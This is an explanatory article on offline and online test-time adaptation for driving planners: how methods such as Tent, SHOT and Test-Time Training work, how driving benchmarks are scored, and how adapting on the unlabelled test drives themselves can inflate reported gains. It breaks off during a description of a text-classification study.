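# Offline test-time adaptation and the measurement of robustness in driving systems

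## Driving models, unfamiliar conditions and adaptation without labels

Test-time adaptation means changing a trained model, or its inputs or outputs, using unlabelled data from the conditions in which the model operates. Unlabelled data lack the right answers, such as marks showing where the pedestrians are in a camera recording. Researchers in automated driving use the technique for conditions that the training data covered poorly, such as fog, a noisy sensor or a new city.

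Suppose developers train a planner, the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path, in clear weather and record fifty drives in fog to test it. They first adapt the planner using images from those fifty drives, then score it on the same drives. The adapted planner scores better than the frozen model, which is the same trained model without adaptation. This comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain on a new foggy drive whose images weren't used for adaptation.

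The answer matters only if the developers want to use the score to predict performance on new drives. If all they need is good plans for those fifty recordings, the score measures that. Some of the improvement may come from adjustment to fog in general, which would help the car in fog next week, and some from adjustment to the particular streets, traffic and light in the recordings, which would not. Using the evaluated recordings before scoring, even without labels, is pre-exposure. Offline adaptation, which works through a collected set of data before any scored prediction, permits pre-exposure but does not require it, since the developers could have adapted the model on other foggy drives.

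### From camera images to a planned path

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes a conventional driving system as a sequence of modules. Perception detects and classifies objects in the sensor data, finds the drivable area and estimates the positions and speeds of other road users. Prediction forecasts where those road users will go over the next several seconds. Planning produces a safe and comfortable path for the car (the "ego vehicle"), and a control layer converts the path into steering, throttle and braking.

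The connections between modules are a weak point. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a detector can improve on its own metric without helping the planner. End-to-end models train the whole chain towards the final driving behaviour. "End-to-end" once meant a network that turned camera images directly into steering commands. Most current systems still have recognisable perception and prediction stages, but these are trained together. UniAD, a much-studied example, organises detection, tracking, mapping and prediction around the plan.

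The output is usually a trajectory, which is a list of future positions, seen from above, at equal time steps. Some planners compute one trajectory directly. Others score a fixed set of candidates and pick the best, as *Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) explains. The model used in that paper scores 8,192 candidates. Choosing from a fixed set makes this kind of planner resemble a classifier.

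Joining the stages also lets errors in one affect the others. A change that makes the perception stage's predictions more confident also alters the plan, but does not necessarily improve it.

### When conditions differ from training

*Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) defines a distribution shift as a difference between training and use in the joint probability of the sensor input x and the right answer y. Fog and sensor noise mostly change x. The images look different, but the right path through a given scene stays roughly the same, although a careful driver slows down in fog. This is covariate shift, the kind that most adaptation methods address. A new camera also causes covariate shift, because its colours, lens and position on the car are different.

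A new city can change the correct driving path as well as the images. Traffic keeps right in Boston and left in Singapore, so two junctions that look alike may require different paths. Xiao and Snoek use the term "concept shift" for a change in the correct output for the same input. Unlabelled images can show that the scenery has changed, but they are much less informative about a change in traffic rules.

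Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, added artificial fog and noise to recorded images at the most severe setting. UniAD's planned positions were on average 0.94 metres from the human driver's on clean images, 1.03 metres in fog and 1.38 metres with noise. The same fog raised the error of an older model, ST-P3, from 3.28 to 5.77 metres, so the damage depends on the model as well as the weather. They trained another model only on data from Boston. Its error was 0.61 metres there and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore, without added fog or noise.

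### Learning without labels

Without labels nobody can compute a model's error, so adaptation lowers some other quantity that tends to fall along with error.

The simplest method only re-estimates normalisation statistics. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from the signals passing through and divide by a standard deviation, so that later layers receive inputs on a familiar scale. The network stores these statistics from training. Fog shifts the signals, and the stored values no longer centre them. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, replaced them with statistics from the disturbed images. For small samples they blended the two:

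mean = (N × training mean + n × test mean) / (N + n)

and likewise for the variance. Here n is the number of test images, and N sets how many images the training statistics count for. With N = 16 and n = 8, a training mean of 2.0 and a test mean of 1.4 give 1.8. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial corruptions, this raised the accuracy of a standard network from 39.2% to 48.6% with batches of eight images. Statistics from all 50,000 test images with a given corruption brought it to 50.7%, so most of the gain needed very little data.

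Re-estimating the statistics can also make a model worse. Without blending, it took about eight images to beat the frozen model, and for a large network pretrained on 3.5 billion images, the adapted statistics raised the corruption error slightly, from 45.7 to 47.3. In driving, consecutive frames resemble one another, so statistics from eight frames in a tunnel describe only the tunnel. Many newer driving models also use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics from each input, so they have no stored statistics to re-estimate.

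Entropy minimisation goes further and trains part of the network. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the probability that the model assigns to class c. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to "pedestrian" and 0.4 to "no pedestrian". With natural logarithms, H is 0.673, close to the maximum of 0.693 for an even split. At 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.325, and at full certainty it is zero. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, re-estimated the normalisation statistics and then adjusted the scale and shift that follow each normalisation step, under 1% of the parameters, in the direction that lowers H. Their reason was empirical: on corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy were more often right. On ImageNet-C the error fell to 44.0%, against 49.9% with re-estimated statistics alone.

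*The Entropy Enigma* (2024) reports that the method works nearly as well on test sets without the images the model first classified correctly, so it does more than make the model more confident in answers that were already correct. In the early steps of adaptation, the network's internal representations of the test images move towards the average representations of the training classes.

However, the two-class example also shows the main weakness of entropy minimization. Suppose a pedestrian is present, but fog has lowered the model's probability for "pedestrian" to 0.4. H is again 0.673, and minimizing entropy for this prediction alone would lower the probability further. At 0.1, entropy would fall to 0.325, as it would for an equally confident correct answer, but the model would be 90% sure that the road was empty. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026)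 makes the general point that swapping the class labels does not change entropy, so low entropy cannot identify the correct classifier.

Wang and colleagues optimise shared parameters over whole batches, so that other images can help correct an uncertain prediction. This protection fails when the batch favours one class. *CAMA* (2026) proves that if the model ranks the same class first for every image in the batch, the average probability of that class is at least exp(−H), where H is now the batch's mean entropy. That probability is therefore at least 0.72 when H is 0.325, and at least 0.95 when H is 0.05. Han, Na and Hwang (2025), in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, often observed models collapsing to a single class for all images, and *COME* (2024) shows accuracy under Tent rising briefly before falling quickly. Adaptation also fails under some shifts. When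 Wang and colleagues moved a classifier from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, adaptation raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

Self-training, or pseudo-labelling, repeatedly runs the model and trains it on its own confident predictions as if they were labels. A confidence threshold of 0.9, for example, excludes a pedestrian detected at 0.4, but it doesn't exclude confident mistakes. If the model is 95% confident that no pedestrian is present when there is one, that prediction becomes a label that trains it to miss pedestrians. Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, regard some wrong pseudo-labels as inevitable under shift. The remedies they list include correcting labels by comparison with similar images, giving suspect labels less weight, and training with a loss that tolerates errors.

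*Tent* compares all three methods on small photographs with the most severe corruptions. The frozen model had an error rate of 40.8%, against 17.3% with re-estimated normalisation statistics, 15.7% with pseudo-labels and 14.3% with entropy minimisation. Re-estimating the statistics alone therefore accounts for most of the gain. The models were adapted offline on the same images used to score them, as with the fifty foggy drives.

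### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the model plans from recorded data, and its plans do not change what it receives next. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, usually in a simulator, so its actions determine its later observations. If a plan drifts 20 centimetres towards the kerb in an open-loop test, the next frame still comes from wherever the human driver was, so the error does not carry over. In a closed-loop test, the next frame comes from 20 centimetres off course, where the model's next plan may be worse. Closed-loop testing is more complicated for a model that adapts, because its own driving produces the data for its next adjustment.

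The benchmark in *NAVSIM* (2024) combines features of open-loop and closed-loop testing. The model receives real sensor data and produces one four-second plan. A simple simulation then moves the car along that plan while the other road users repeat their recorded motion. The model is not queried again, so the test is open-loop by the definition above, but it can detect a collision that the plan would have caused.

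### How the tests score driving

The L2 error is the distance in metres between the planned position and the human driver's recorded position, typically reported for horizons of one, two and three seconds. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) documents two conventions for calculating it. Some code averages the errors at all time steps up to the horizon, and some uses only the error at the horizon. If the errors at half-second steps are 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1 metres, the two-second L2 is 0.6 metres with averaging and 1.1 metres without it. A deeper objection to L2 is that it penalises any departure from the human's path, including a safe one.

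To compute the collision rate on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore, the evaluator places a box the size of the car at each planned position and checks whether it overlaps the boxes of vehicles and pedestrians (*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, 2023). *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) points out that the usual version wrongly keeps the car's heading fixed even through a turn.

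NAVSIM's PDM score combines several criteria:

PDM = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC is 0 after an at-fault collision with a road user, 0.5 after one with a static object and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. EP measures progress along the route, TTC falls to 0 if the car comes too close to a collision, and C measures comfort. A run with EP at 0.8 and every other measure at 1 scores 0.92, but an at-fault collision with a pedestrian would reduce that score to 0. On the benchmark's filtered scenes, the human drivers reach 95%, and a car that simply holds its speed and heading reaches 22%. The evaluator computes the score for each scene and then averages the scores. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the formula to averaged columns, which gives a different number.

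Closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator use a driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by an infraction penalty. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* sets the penalty at 1 / (1 + Σ c·n), where n is the number of infractions of each type and c is that type's coefficient. A car that completes 80% of a route, hits one vehicle (0.70) and runs one red light (0.40) scores 80 / 2.1, or 38.1. An older form, which the Bench2Drive benchmark still uses, multiplies together a factor for each infraction, here 0.60 and 0.70, and gives 33.6 for the same drive. CARLA dropped it because competitors could score higher by stopping early to avoid further infractions.

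*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used published results to compare open-loop measures with closed-loop driving score. The rank correlation with driving score was −0.36 for L2 error, over seven methods, and 0.90 for the PDM score, over eight. The negative sign for L2 is expected, but seven methods are too few to distinguish a weak relation from none. Both correlations are across different models, so they don't show whether one model's open-loop gain from adaptation carries over to closed loop.

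### Recovery rate

Adaptation studies often report the share of the lost performance that adaptation wins back:

recovery rate = (disturbed − adapted) / (disturbed − clean) × 100%

In the noise experiment by Fang and colleagues, UniAD's L2 error was 0.94 metres without noise, 1.38 metres with noise and 1.25 metres after adaptation. Adaptation removed 0.13 metres, or 29.5%, of the 0.44-metre increase caused by the noise.

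The percentage becomes unstable when the disturbance did little damage. For CoIRL-AD, another model in the experiment, the three errors were 0.63, 0.65 and 0.63 metres, and the recovery rate was 94.8%. A one-centimetre change in error would shift that rate by about 50 percentage points, compared with about 2 for UniAD. The mean L2 recovery over the six models was 36.4%, but it would be 24.7% without CoIRL-AD.

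The same thing happens in closed loop, where Fang and colleagues tested on only ten routes. Noise lowered one model's driving score from 54.56 to 52.14, and adaptation raised it to 56.01, a recovery rate of 159.88%. Adaptation raised another model's score by more, from 40.56 to 45.28, but its recovery rate was 11.25% because noise had lowered its score by 42 points. The first model's recovery rate is about fourteen times the second's despite its smaller gain, so the rate should be reported with the three scores used to calculate it.

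## What online and offline adaptation may see before a prediction is scored

Take a recorded drive of N frames, x₁ to x_N, for which a planner must produce one plan per frame. For the plan at frame t, online adaptation may use frames 1 to t and nothing later. Offline adaptation on the same drive may use all N frames, as often as the developers like, before the model produces any plan that counts. With θ₀ for the parameters of the frozen model:

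online: plan t = f(x_t; θ_t), where θ_t depends only on θ₀ and x₁, …, x_t

offline: plan t = f(x_t; θ*), where θ* depends on θ₀ and x₁, …, x_N

Neither line contains the correct answers y₁ to y_N. To tell online from offline adaptation, one can replace every frame after the fortieth with different images and run the procedure again. If the adaptation is online, the plan for frame 40 stays the same. *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* (Su, Xu and Jia, 2022) uses this criterion, requiring that no later sample affect the prediction for a sample that arrives at time T.

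### The two algorithms

Online adaptation goes through the drive in order:

1. Start with the trained parameters θ₀.
2. Receive frame t.
3. Compute the plan for frame t with the current parameters and store it for scoring.
4. Update the parameters on frame t, and on earlier frames if the method keeps them.
5. Move to frame t + 1 and return to step 2.

Offline adaptation finishes all its updates first:

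1. Collect an adaptation set, which may or may not include the evaluated drive.
2. Update the parameters on each frame or batch in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 for the chosen number of passes.
4. Fix the parameters.
5. Compute the plans for the evaluated drive and score them.

In the online version above, the model plans for frame t before it updates on frame t, so the update can only affect later plans. Some methods swap steps 3 and 4, but they are still online because frame t has already arrived. In offline adaptation on the evaluated drive, every frame has contributed to the parameters once per pass before the model plans for it.

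Tent, the entropy method, adapts partly before a prediction and partly after it. It computes the normalisation statistics from the current batch before predicting, so they affect that prediction. The gradient step on the scale and shift parameters comes afterwards and, as Wang and colleagues note, helps only the next batch unless the model processes the same batch again. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) updates the model before predicting. Updating after the prediction makes sense in classical online learning, where the true answer arrives at that point, but in test-time adaptation the true answer never arrives, so waiting brings no new information.

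Batches complicate the frame-by-frame definition. Liang, He and Tan acknowledge in their survey that predictions within a batch influence one another. This does little harm in tests on unrelated photographs, which have no natural order, but a planner can't wait for its batch to fill. Suppose the camera records two frames per second and the model computes its statistics over batches of eight. The plan for the first frame in a batch then depends on seven later frames. To follow the online rule, the model must hold that plan back until the eighth frame arrives 3.5 seconds later, after the three seconds the plan covers have passed.

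Repeated updates don't make a method offline. Wang and colleagues tested Tent on street images from the Cityscapes dataset, where the model assigns a class such as road or car to every pixel. Ten update steps on a single image at a time gave a score of 36.4%, measured as overlap with the correct regions, against 35.8% for offline adaptation and 28.8% for the frozen model. In one-pass tests, Su and colleagues let each method keep a queue of recent images and update on it several times. "One-pass" therefore restricts the order in which data arrive and the model outputs predictions, but not the number of gradient steps.

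### Five access conditions

Five conditions cover most of what developers do with a test drive:

| Condition | Data for adaptation before the plan at frame t | Use of test labels before the final score |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | None | None |
| Online | Frames 1 to t of this drive | None |
| Held-out adaptation | Other drives in the same conditions | None |
| Pre-exposure without labels | All N frames of this drive | None |
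| Pre-exposure with settings chosen by test labels | All N frames of this drive | To choose settings |

A hypothetical foggy drive lasts 100 frames at two frames per second, or 50 seconds. At frame 40, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The pedestrian is barely visible at first but clear by frame 44.

The frozen planner handles frame 40 with the same parameters it used for frame 1. It may still take earlier frames as input, for example to track a moving car.

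With online adaptation in the plan-first order, the planner starts frame 1 with no adaptation. By frame 40 it has adapted on 39 frames of this fog and this street, and by frame 100 on 99. The average over the drive is 49.5 frames of adaptation per plan. The planner still receives frame 40 as input when it plans for that frame, so it may already react to the barely visible pedestrian. But its parameters don't yet reflect that frame, as they would if the method updated first.

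For held-out adaptation, the developers adapt the planner for five passes on a different foggy drive, also of 100 frames. They then fix the parameters and run the planner on the evaluated drive. The planner is already adapted to fog at the first frame, but not to the street, van or pedestrian in that drive.

Pre-exposure without labels applies the same five passes to the evaluated drive. Before the planner produces its first plan, it has processed the pedestrian's approach five times, including the frames in which the pedestrian is clearly visible. Frames 41 to 46 also contain evidence of the correct answer at frame 40, because they show how the camera moved over the next three seconds, and the L2 error is measured against the human driver's path over those seconds. A method that updates on single images cannot directly exploit this, but one that compares consecutive frames might. Withholding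 labels is therefore a weaker guarantee for a planner than for a model that classifies photographs.

In the last condition, the developers repeat the pre-exposure with three learning rates and five numbers of passes, which gives them 15 adapted planners. They compare all 15 with the human driver's path on this drive and report the best. The reported result therefore depends on the labels, even though no update used them. Wang and colleagues left one competitor, DIRT-T, out of their experiments partly because its developers tuned it with labelled target data. *Test-time Adaptation* (Volpi, 2023) describes a driving-scene benchmark that keeps the choice of settings away from the test set. Researchers train a model on images from a video game and compare adaptation strategies on a separate simulated dataset. They then run only the best strategy on the test sequences, which contain rain, night,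 snow and fog.

The five conditions are not cumulative. Held-out adaptation has the advantage at frame 1, before online adaptation has had any data to use, but only online adaptation can adjust to the particular street being driven. Developers can also combine the two by adapting on other foggy drives first and then continuing online. Settings can be chosen using test labels even without pre-exposure, as when someone picks an online method's learning rate by its test score.

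Comparing the conditions separates a gain into three parts. How much held-out adaptation improves on the frozen model estimates the transferable gain, which remains on new drives in the same conditions. If pre-exposure scores higher than held-out adaptation with an equal amount of data, the difference is the exposure effect. Any further increase from choosing settings by test results is the selection effect.

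### Where the established methods belong

Test-Time Training, the method of Sun and colleagues, changes the original training as well as the test. The network learns its main task alongside an auxiliary one, predicting whether an image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The program rotates the image itself, so the auxiliary task needs no human labels. At test time, the standard version makes randomly cropped and mirrored copies of one image, takes ten gradient steps on the rotation task, predicts the image's class and then resets the network to its original parameters. The online version takes one step per image and keeps the update. The prediction for image t therefore uses only image t in the standard version and images 1 to t in the online version, so both meet the online condition.

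Sun and colleagues compared their online version with a domain-adaptation method that trained on the whole unlabelled test set along with the original training data. They called the other method "an oracle rather than a baseline" because it had more information at all times. The online version still made fewer errors on 13 of 15 types of image corruption. In fog, its error rate was 16.9%, compared with 17.2% for the other method. Their explanation is that the other method needed features that suited both the training and the test images, while the online version could specialise in the test images.

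Wang and colleagues tested Tent both online and offline. The 44.0% error on ImageNet-C came from online updates. When they first updated the model on the test images and then repeated the predictions, the error was 42.3%. They also adapted a classifier trained on photographed house numbers to handwritten digits, and reported errors for "online updates" of 12.5% after one pass and 8.4% after ten. Only the 12.5% is an online result by the definition above, because from the second pass on, the model has already adapted to every test image.

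SHOT, which Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, introduced, belongs to source-free domain adaptation. This means adapting a trained model to new conditions without going back to the training data. SHOT leaves the final classifier alone and retrains the layers that extract features, with a loss that rewards predictions that are confident for each image and varied across the whole set. It also creates pseudo-labels as follows:

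1. Run the model on all the new images and record their features and predicted class probabilities.
2. For each class, average the features of all images, weighted by the probability of that class. This average is the class's centroid.
3. Give each image the label of the nearest centroid.
4. Recompute the centroids from these labels and assign the labels once more.
5. Train on the result, then start again at step 1 in the next pass, for up to 15 passes.

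Every centroid is an average over the whole set, so the last image can change the label assigned to the first. Liang, Hu and Feng define the aim as predicting the labels of those same images, which makes this pre-exposure. In their digit experiments, however, they adapt on the new dataset's training images and score the model on its standard test images, which is held-out adaptation. The same algorithm can therefore fall under either condition, depending on the data split.

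*Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) discusses the tradeoffs of training on unlabelled data from the test conditions. Such data makes the problem easier, because most of the shift is in the inputs and unlabelled examples reveal it in advance. But the resulting model works only in the conditions for which someone has prepared data. A planner adapted on foggy drives, for instance, has not been prepared for snow.

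Su and colleagues sort methods by whether they require a change to the original training, as Test-Time Training does, and whether they follow the one-pass rule. They call any method that breaks the rule "multi-pass". Such methods typically update the model on all the test data for several passes before predicting. Tent is normally one-pass and SHOT multi-pass, though each can run either way. Whether a method changes the original training matters to a developer who receives a finished driving model and can't retrain it, but it doesn't determine how much of the test drive the model may use.

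Su and colleagues list Test-Time Training as multi-pass, which is puzzling. Neither version that Sun and colleagues describe uses a later image for an earlier prediction, so both meet the one-pass rule as Su and colleagues state it.

The survey by Liang, He and Tan divides the field into three categories, which they explain with a test set of m batches. The table combines their account with two properties that *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2023) lists for each category:

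| Category | Use of the m batches | Immediate prediction | Updates carry over to the next batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time domain adaptation | All m, in several passes, before the final predictions | No | No |
| Test-time batch adaptation | Each batch separately | Yes | No |
| Online test-time adaptation | Each batch once, in order | Yes | Yes |

SHOT is an example of test-time domain adaptation, standard Test-Time Training is an example of batch adaptation, and Tent is an example of online adaptation. Liang, He and Tan add that an online method becomes test-time domain adaptation when it makes several passes over the full set. The category therefore describes a particular experiment better than it describes a method, and readers can't tell from the word "Tent" alone in a results table whether it was run online or over several passes.

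Neither scheme has a separate category for held-out adaptation. Liang, He and Tan define test-time domain adaptation as requiring all the test data during adaptation, while Su and colleagues ask only about later test samples. A planner adapted on other foggy drives doesn't break a one-pass rule, but it isn't adapting online either. The term "test-time adaptation" doesn't settle how to classify it, because authors use the term differently. Xiao and Snoek reserve it for adaptation during prediction and treat adaptation on the entire target set beforehand as a separate field. Volpi and the survey by Liang, He and Tan include both.

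### When the given recordings are the whole task

Inductive learning aims for a general rule that will work on new cases, while transductive learning aims only for the right answers to a particular set of cases already at hand. Vladimir Vapnik, who brought transductive learning into computer science in the 1990s, advised people with a specific problem to "not solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". Xiao and Snoek trace test-time adaptation back to this advice.

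As a result, the prediction for one case can depend on the other cases in the set. A planner adapted on drives A and B together may produce a different plan for frame 40 of drive A than the same planner adapted on A and C. A fixed rule that used only frame 40 would produce the same plan both times.

The distinction also applies to evaluation. Volpi calls an evaluation transductive when researchers adapt and test on the same data, and inductive when they test on different data. For parameters θ* that came from adapting on x₁ to x_N:

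transductive error = (1/N) × Σ loss(f(x_i; θ*), y_i), over the same N frames

inductive error = expected loss(f(x_new; θ*), y_new), over new frames from the same conditions

Both lines use the same adapted model and differ only in the frames it is evaluated on. We can estimate the inductive error from new drives. The transductive error can replace that estimate only if adaptation did not reduce error more on the frames it used than on new ones.

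Pre-exposure is legitimate when the given recordings are the whole task. Suppose a company wants a model to mark every pedestrian in fifty foggy recordings, to save its annotators work, and will not use the model on any other drive. The model may use frame 44 to find a pedestrian in frame 40, because all the frames already exist. To estimate how well the model marks pedestrians across the fifty recordings, the company can have people label a random sample of the frames and score the model on that sample. But it should not use the same sample to choose the learning rate, because the score would then overstate the quality of the marks on the remaining frames.

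Plans for recorded drives are rarely useful in themselves. The car has already finished its drive, so a better plan for frame 40 can't change how it drove. Researchers usually score such plans to learn how the planner would drive elsewhere, which is an inductive question.

Online adaptation also fits the parameters to the cases that the model must handle, and Sun and colleagues say their approach shares the philosophy of transductive learning. But it uses only data that a deployed car would also have. A car in unfamiliar fog can update on frame 40 before planning for it, as the model did in the test, but it can't yet update on frame 41.

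### Two meanings of "offline"

Some researchers use "offline" to describe the timing of a test instead. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2024) calls the usual procedure for methods such as Tent offline because the data stream reveals the next sample only after the method has adapted, made its prediction and updated its parameters, however long that takes. Even so, no prediction in this procedure depends on a later sample.

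Both usages appear in *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026). The paper studies online adaptation, in which the system must predict on the current input before it observes the next one. It calls the conventional way of testing such methods "offline", meaning that a new batch arrives only after adaptation on the previous batch has finished. "Waiting stream" is a less confusing name for that arrangement.

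Suppose Tent needs 1.5 seconds to adapt to each frame of the foggy drive, which has a new frame every half second. If the stream waits, Tent adapts on all 100 frames, and the test takes 150 seconds for a 50-second drive. Tent is then online in how it uses data but "offline" in Alfarra and colleagues' sense. On the road, the frames would keep coming, and Tent could adapt on only about a third of them. Alfarra and colleagues propose a test that imposes this limit by streaming frames at a constant speed.

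Whether a planner updates before or after planning also affects its timing. Sreeram and colleagues distinguish adaptation before a prediction, which delays that prediction, from adaptation after it, which can keep the system busy when the next input is due.

Conversely, a planner could pass the timing test even if it had adapted on every frame of the drive in advance. Developers could adapt it overnight on all 100 frames, fix its parameters and run it the next morning on a stream that doesn't pause for computation. The planner would make no further updates, so it would run as fast as the frozen one and deliver every plan on time.

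## How seeing the test scenes in advance can raise the score

A planner adapted on an unlabelled test drive can benefit in several ways from having processed the frames, even though they come with no right answers to memorise.

### From unlabelled frames to a higher score

Later frames can improve the plans for earlier ones. In the foggy example drive, the pedestrian is barely visible at frame 40 but clear by frame 44. A self-training method can use the confident detection at frame 44 as a label and make the model more sensitive to the pedestrian's coat and outline in that fog. On the next pass, the model's probability for a pedestrian at frame 40 might rise from 0.4 to 0.7, and the planner would brake up to two seconds earlier.

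Pre-exposure also removes the start-up period, when online adaptation has not yet had enough data from the new conditions to help. *MOS* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what a longer run can add. The researchers took a lidar detector, which draws boxes around cars in laser scans, and adapted it online to scans with simulated gaps in the laser echoes. They then went back to the first 32 scans of the run. On these, the 32nd checkpoint had an average precision of 4.14 out of 100, while the combined checkpoints from the end of the run reached 14.04. Because the run had included these scans, the improvement mixes the effects of longer adaptation and exposure.

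A complete set of recordings also shows how common each kind of weather and object is. If forty of the fifty test drives are in fog and the other ten are in snow, normalisation statistics computed from the whole set reflect that mix from the first plan. An online method that starts with the foggy drives has no data on snow until it reaches the snowy drives.

Counting test items before training can distort a score, even when the count uses no answers. Moscovich and Rosset (2019) show this with a small statistical model in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*. Each item belongs to one of several equally common categories, and each category has its own numerical answer. Before training, a program counts the training and test items together and merges every category with fewer than two items into a "rare" category, for which the prediction is always zero. A test item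 counts towards its own category, so one training item of the same kind is enough to keep that category separate. A new item is not counted, so its category needs two items already in the data. With 20 categories, 20 training items, one test item and no noise, their formulas give an expected squared error of 0.36 on the test item and 0.72 on a new one. Something similar could happen with trams, for example, if only one appears in the test drives and the adaptation method relies on class counts.

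Repeated passes over the test scenes fit the model to those particular frames. Moscovich and Rosset give an extreme example, a transformation that leaves every collected input unchanged and replaces any other input with one fixed value. On a simple regression problem, a model that receives the transformed inputs makes no errors on the test items. On new items it can do no better than guessing the average every time, and collecting more data doesn't help. They call the construction pathological, and nobody would adapt a planner this way, but it proves that adapting without labels doesn't guarantee an accurate score.

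Fitting particular frames can also lower the score. *Universal Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation by Mitigating Common-Class Bias* (2024) reports that on Office-Home, a standard image collection, every method was less accurate on the unlabelled images it had adapted on than on held-out images, because the models had overfitted to wrong pseudo-labels for particular images. If a planner's perception stage wrongly labels frame 40 "no pedestrian" on the first pass, four more passes reinforce that mistake on a frame that counts towards the score.

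Finally, kerbs, lane markings and buildings stay in place from one drive to the next, and parked cars stay for hours. A lorry may hide a junction in one frame, but the junction may be clearly visible in another frame or on another drive down the same street.

Adapting on similar held-out drives would also remove the start-up period and teach the model the usual mix of weather and objects. The other advantages require adapting on the evaluated drives themselves, although held-out drives through the same streets could teach the model those streets.

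### Splitting a reported gain

To separate the transferable gain from the exposure effect, the team needs three scores on the same drives:

transferable gain = held-out score − frozen score

exposure effect = pre-exposed score − held-out score

reported gain = pre-exposed score − frozen score = transferable gain + exposure effect

In this invented example, a drive has 100 frames. The score is an average over those frames, with a maximum of 100, and nobody has used test labels to choose settings.

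| Condition | Score | Gain over frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 60 | – |
| Online | 72 | 12 |
| Held-out adaptation | 74 | 14 |
| Pre-exposure without labels | 78 | 18 |

The reported gain of 18 points consists of 14 transferable points and 4 from the exposure effect. A team that expected a score of 78 on the next foggy drive would be about 4 points too optimistic, assuming that drive is as hard as this one.

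Subtracting the online score would give an exposure effect of 6, which is too high because it includes the online planner's start-up loss. Suppose the online planner scores 60 on the first 20 frames, while it has too little data to improve, and 75 on the other 80. Its average is (20 × 60 + 80 × 75) / 100 = 72, which is 3 points lower than it would be without the start-up period. Held-out adaptation would avoid that loss without any access to the evaluated drive.

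The ranking of online and held-out adaptation depends partly on how long the test drives are. After its 20 weak startup frames, the online planner scores 75, slightly more than the held-out planner's 74, because it keeps adjusting to the street it is on. The weak frames matter less on a longer drive. If the other figures stayed the same, the two methods would tie at 300 frames, and online adaptation would score higher on longer drives.

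The exposure effect can be negative, as on Office-Home. It also depends on what counts as a new drive. If the held-out drives pass through the same streets as the evaluated ones, knowledge of those streets raises both scores and is included in the transferable gain. Including it is reasonable for a shuttle bus on a fixed route, but not for a car that will drive in another town.

The team could instead adapt one planner and compare its score on the drives it adapted on with its score on new drives. If the drives are split at random into two equally large sets, this comparison has the same expected result. In a small test, however, the new drives may happen to be harder. Scoring both planners on the same drives avoids this problem.

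### Equal amounts of adaptation data

Both planners must also adapt on the same amount of data. Suppose one planner adapts on fifty test drives and scores 78, while the other adapts on only ten held-out drives and scores 71. If the second planner would have scored 74 with fifty held-out drives, then 3 of the 7 points between them come from the extra forty drives and only 4 come from seeing the test scenes in advance.

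The imbalance can also make pre-exposure look harmful. To check whether Tent's improvement was specific to the images it adapted on, Wang and colleagues adapted a model on the new dataset's training images, without labels, and scored it on the test images. With small photographs under the most severe corruptions, the error was 34.2%, compared with 37.3% when the model adapted on the test images. With handwritten digits, the errors were 6.5% and 8.2%. But the photograph dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and the digit dataset has 60,000 and 10,000. When they cut the training images to the number of test images, the errors differed by less than 0.1%.

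On the photographs, the exposure effect was close to zero, while the frozen model's error was 67.2%, about 30 percentage points higher than the adapted model's. Nearly all of Tent's gain was therefore transferable. However, the test images were unrelated to one another, so there were no later frames or familiar streets to exploit. Tent also adjusts fewer than 1% of the parameters, which limits how closely it can fit individual images. A method that retrains most of a planner on consecutive video frames might behave differently.

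The two adaptation sets should match in the number and length of drives and in the conditions, not only in the number of frames. Consecutive frames look alike, so a hundred frames from one drive contain less variety than ten frames from each of ten drives. Both planners should also make the same number of passes over their sets.

Whether researchers make such a comparison often depends on whether the dataset has an official division into training and test images. According to *CoSDA* (2023), three popular collections for adaptation research, Office-Home, Office31 and VisDA, have none, so most methods adapt and test on the same images. DomainNet has one, and researchers adapt on one part and test on the other. A division is easy to add. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) splits Office31 and Office-Home 80/20 within each class and tests on the smaller part, which represents data the model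 has not seen before deployment. In semantic segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel, the survey *Semantic Image Segmentation* (2023) describes testing on held-out images as the preferred practice.

### Evidence from text and statistics

The most thorough measurement of the exposure effect comes from text classification. Dubey (2024), in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, used 25 tasks and two language models, BERT and GPT-2. For each task, Dubey compared three versions of the same model:

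1. a version with no extra pretraining;
2. a version with extra pretraining on 50 to 500 unlabelled texts that were independent of the test set;
3. a version with extra pretraining on the same number of test texts, without their labels.

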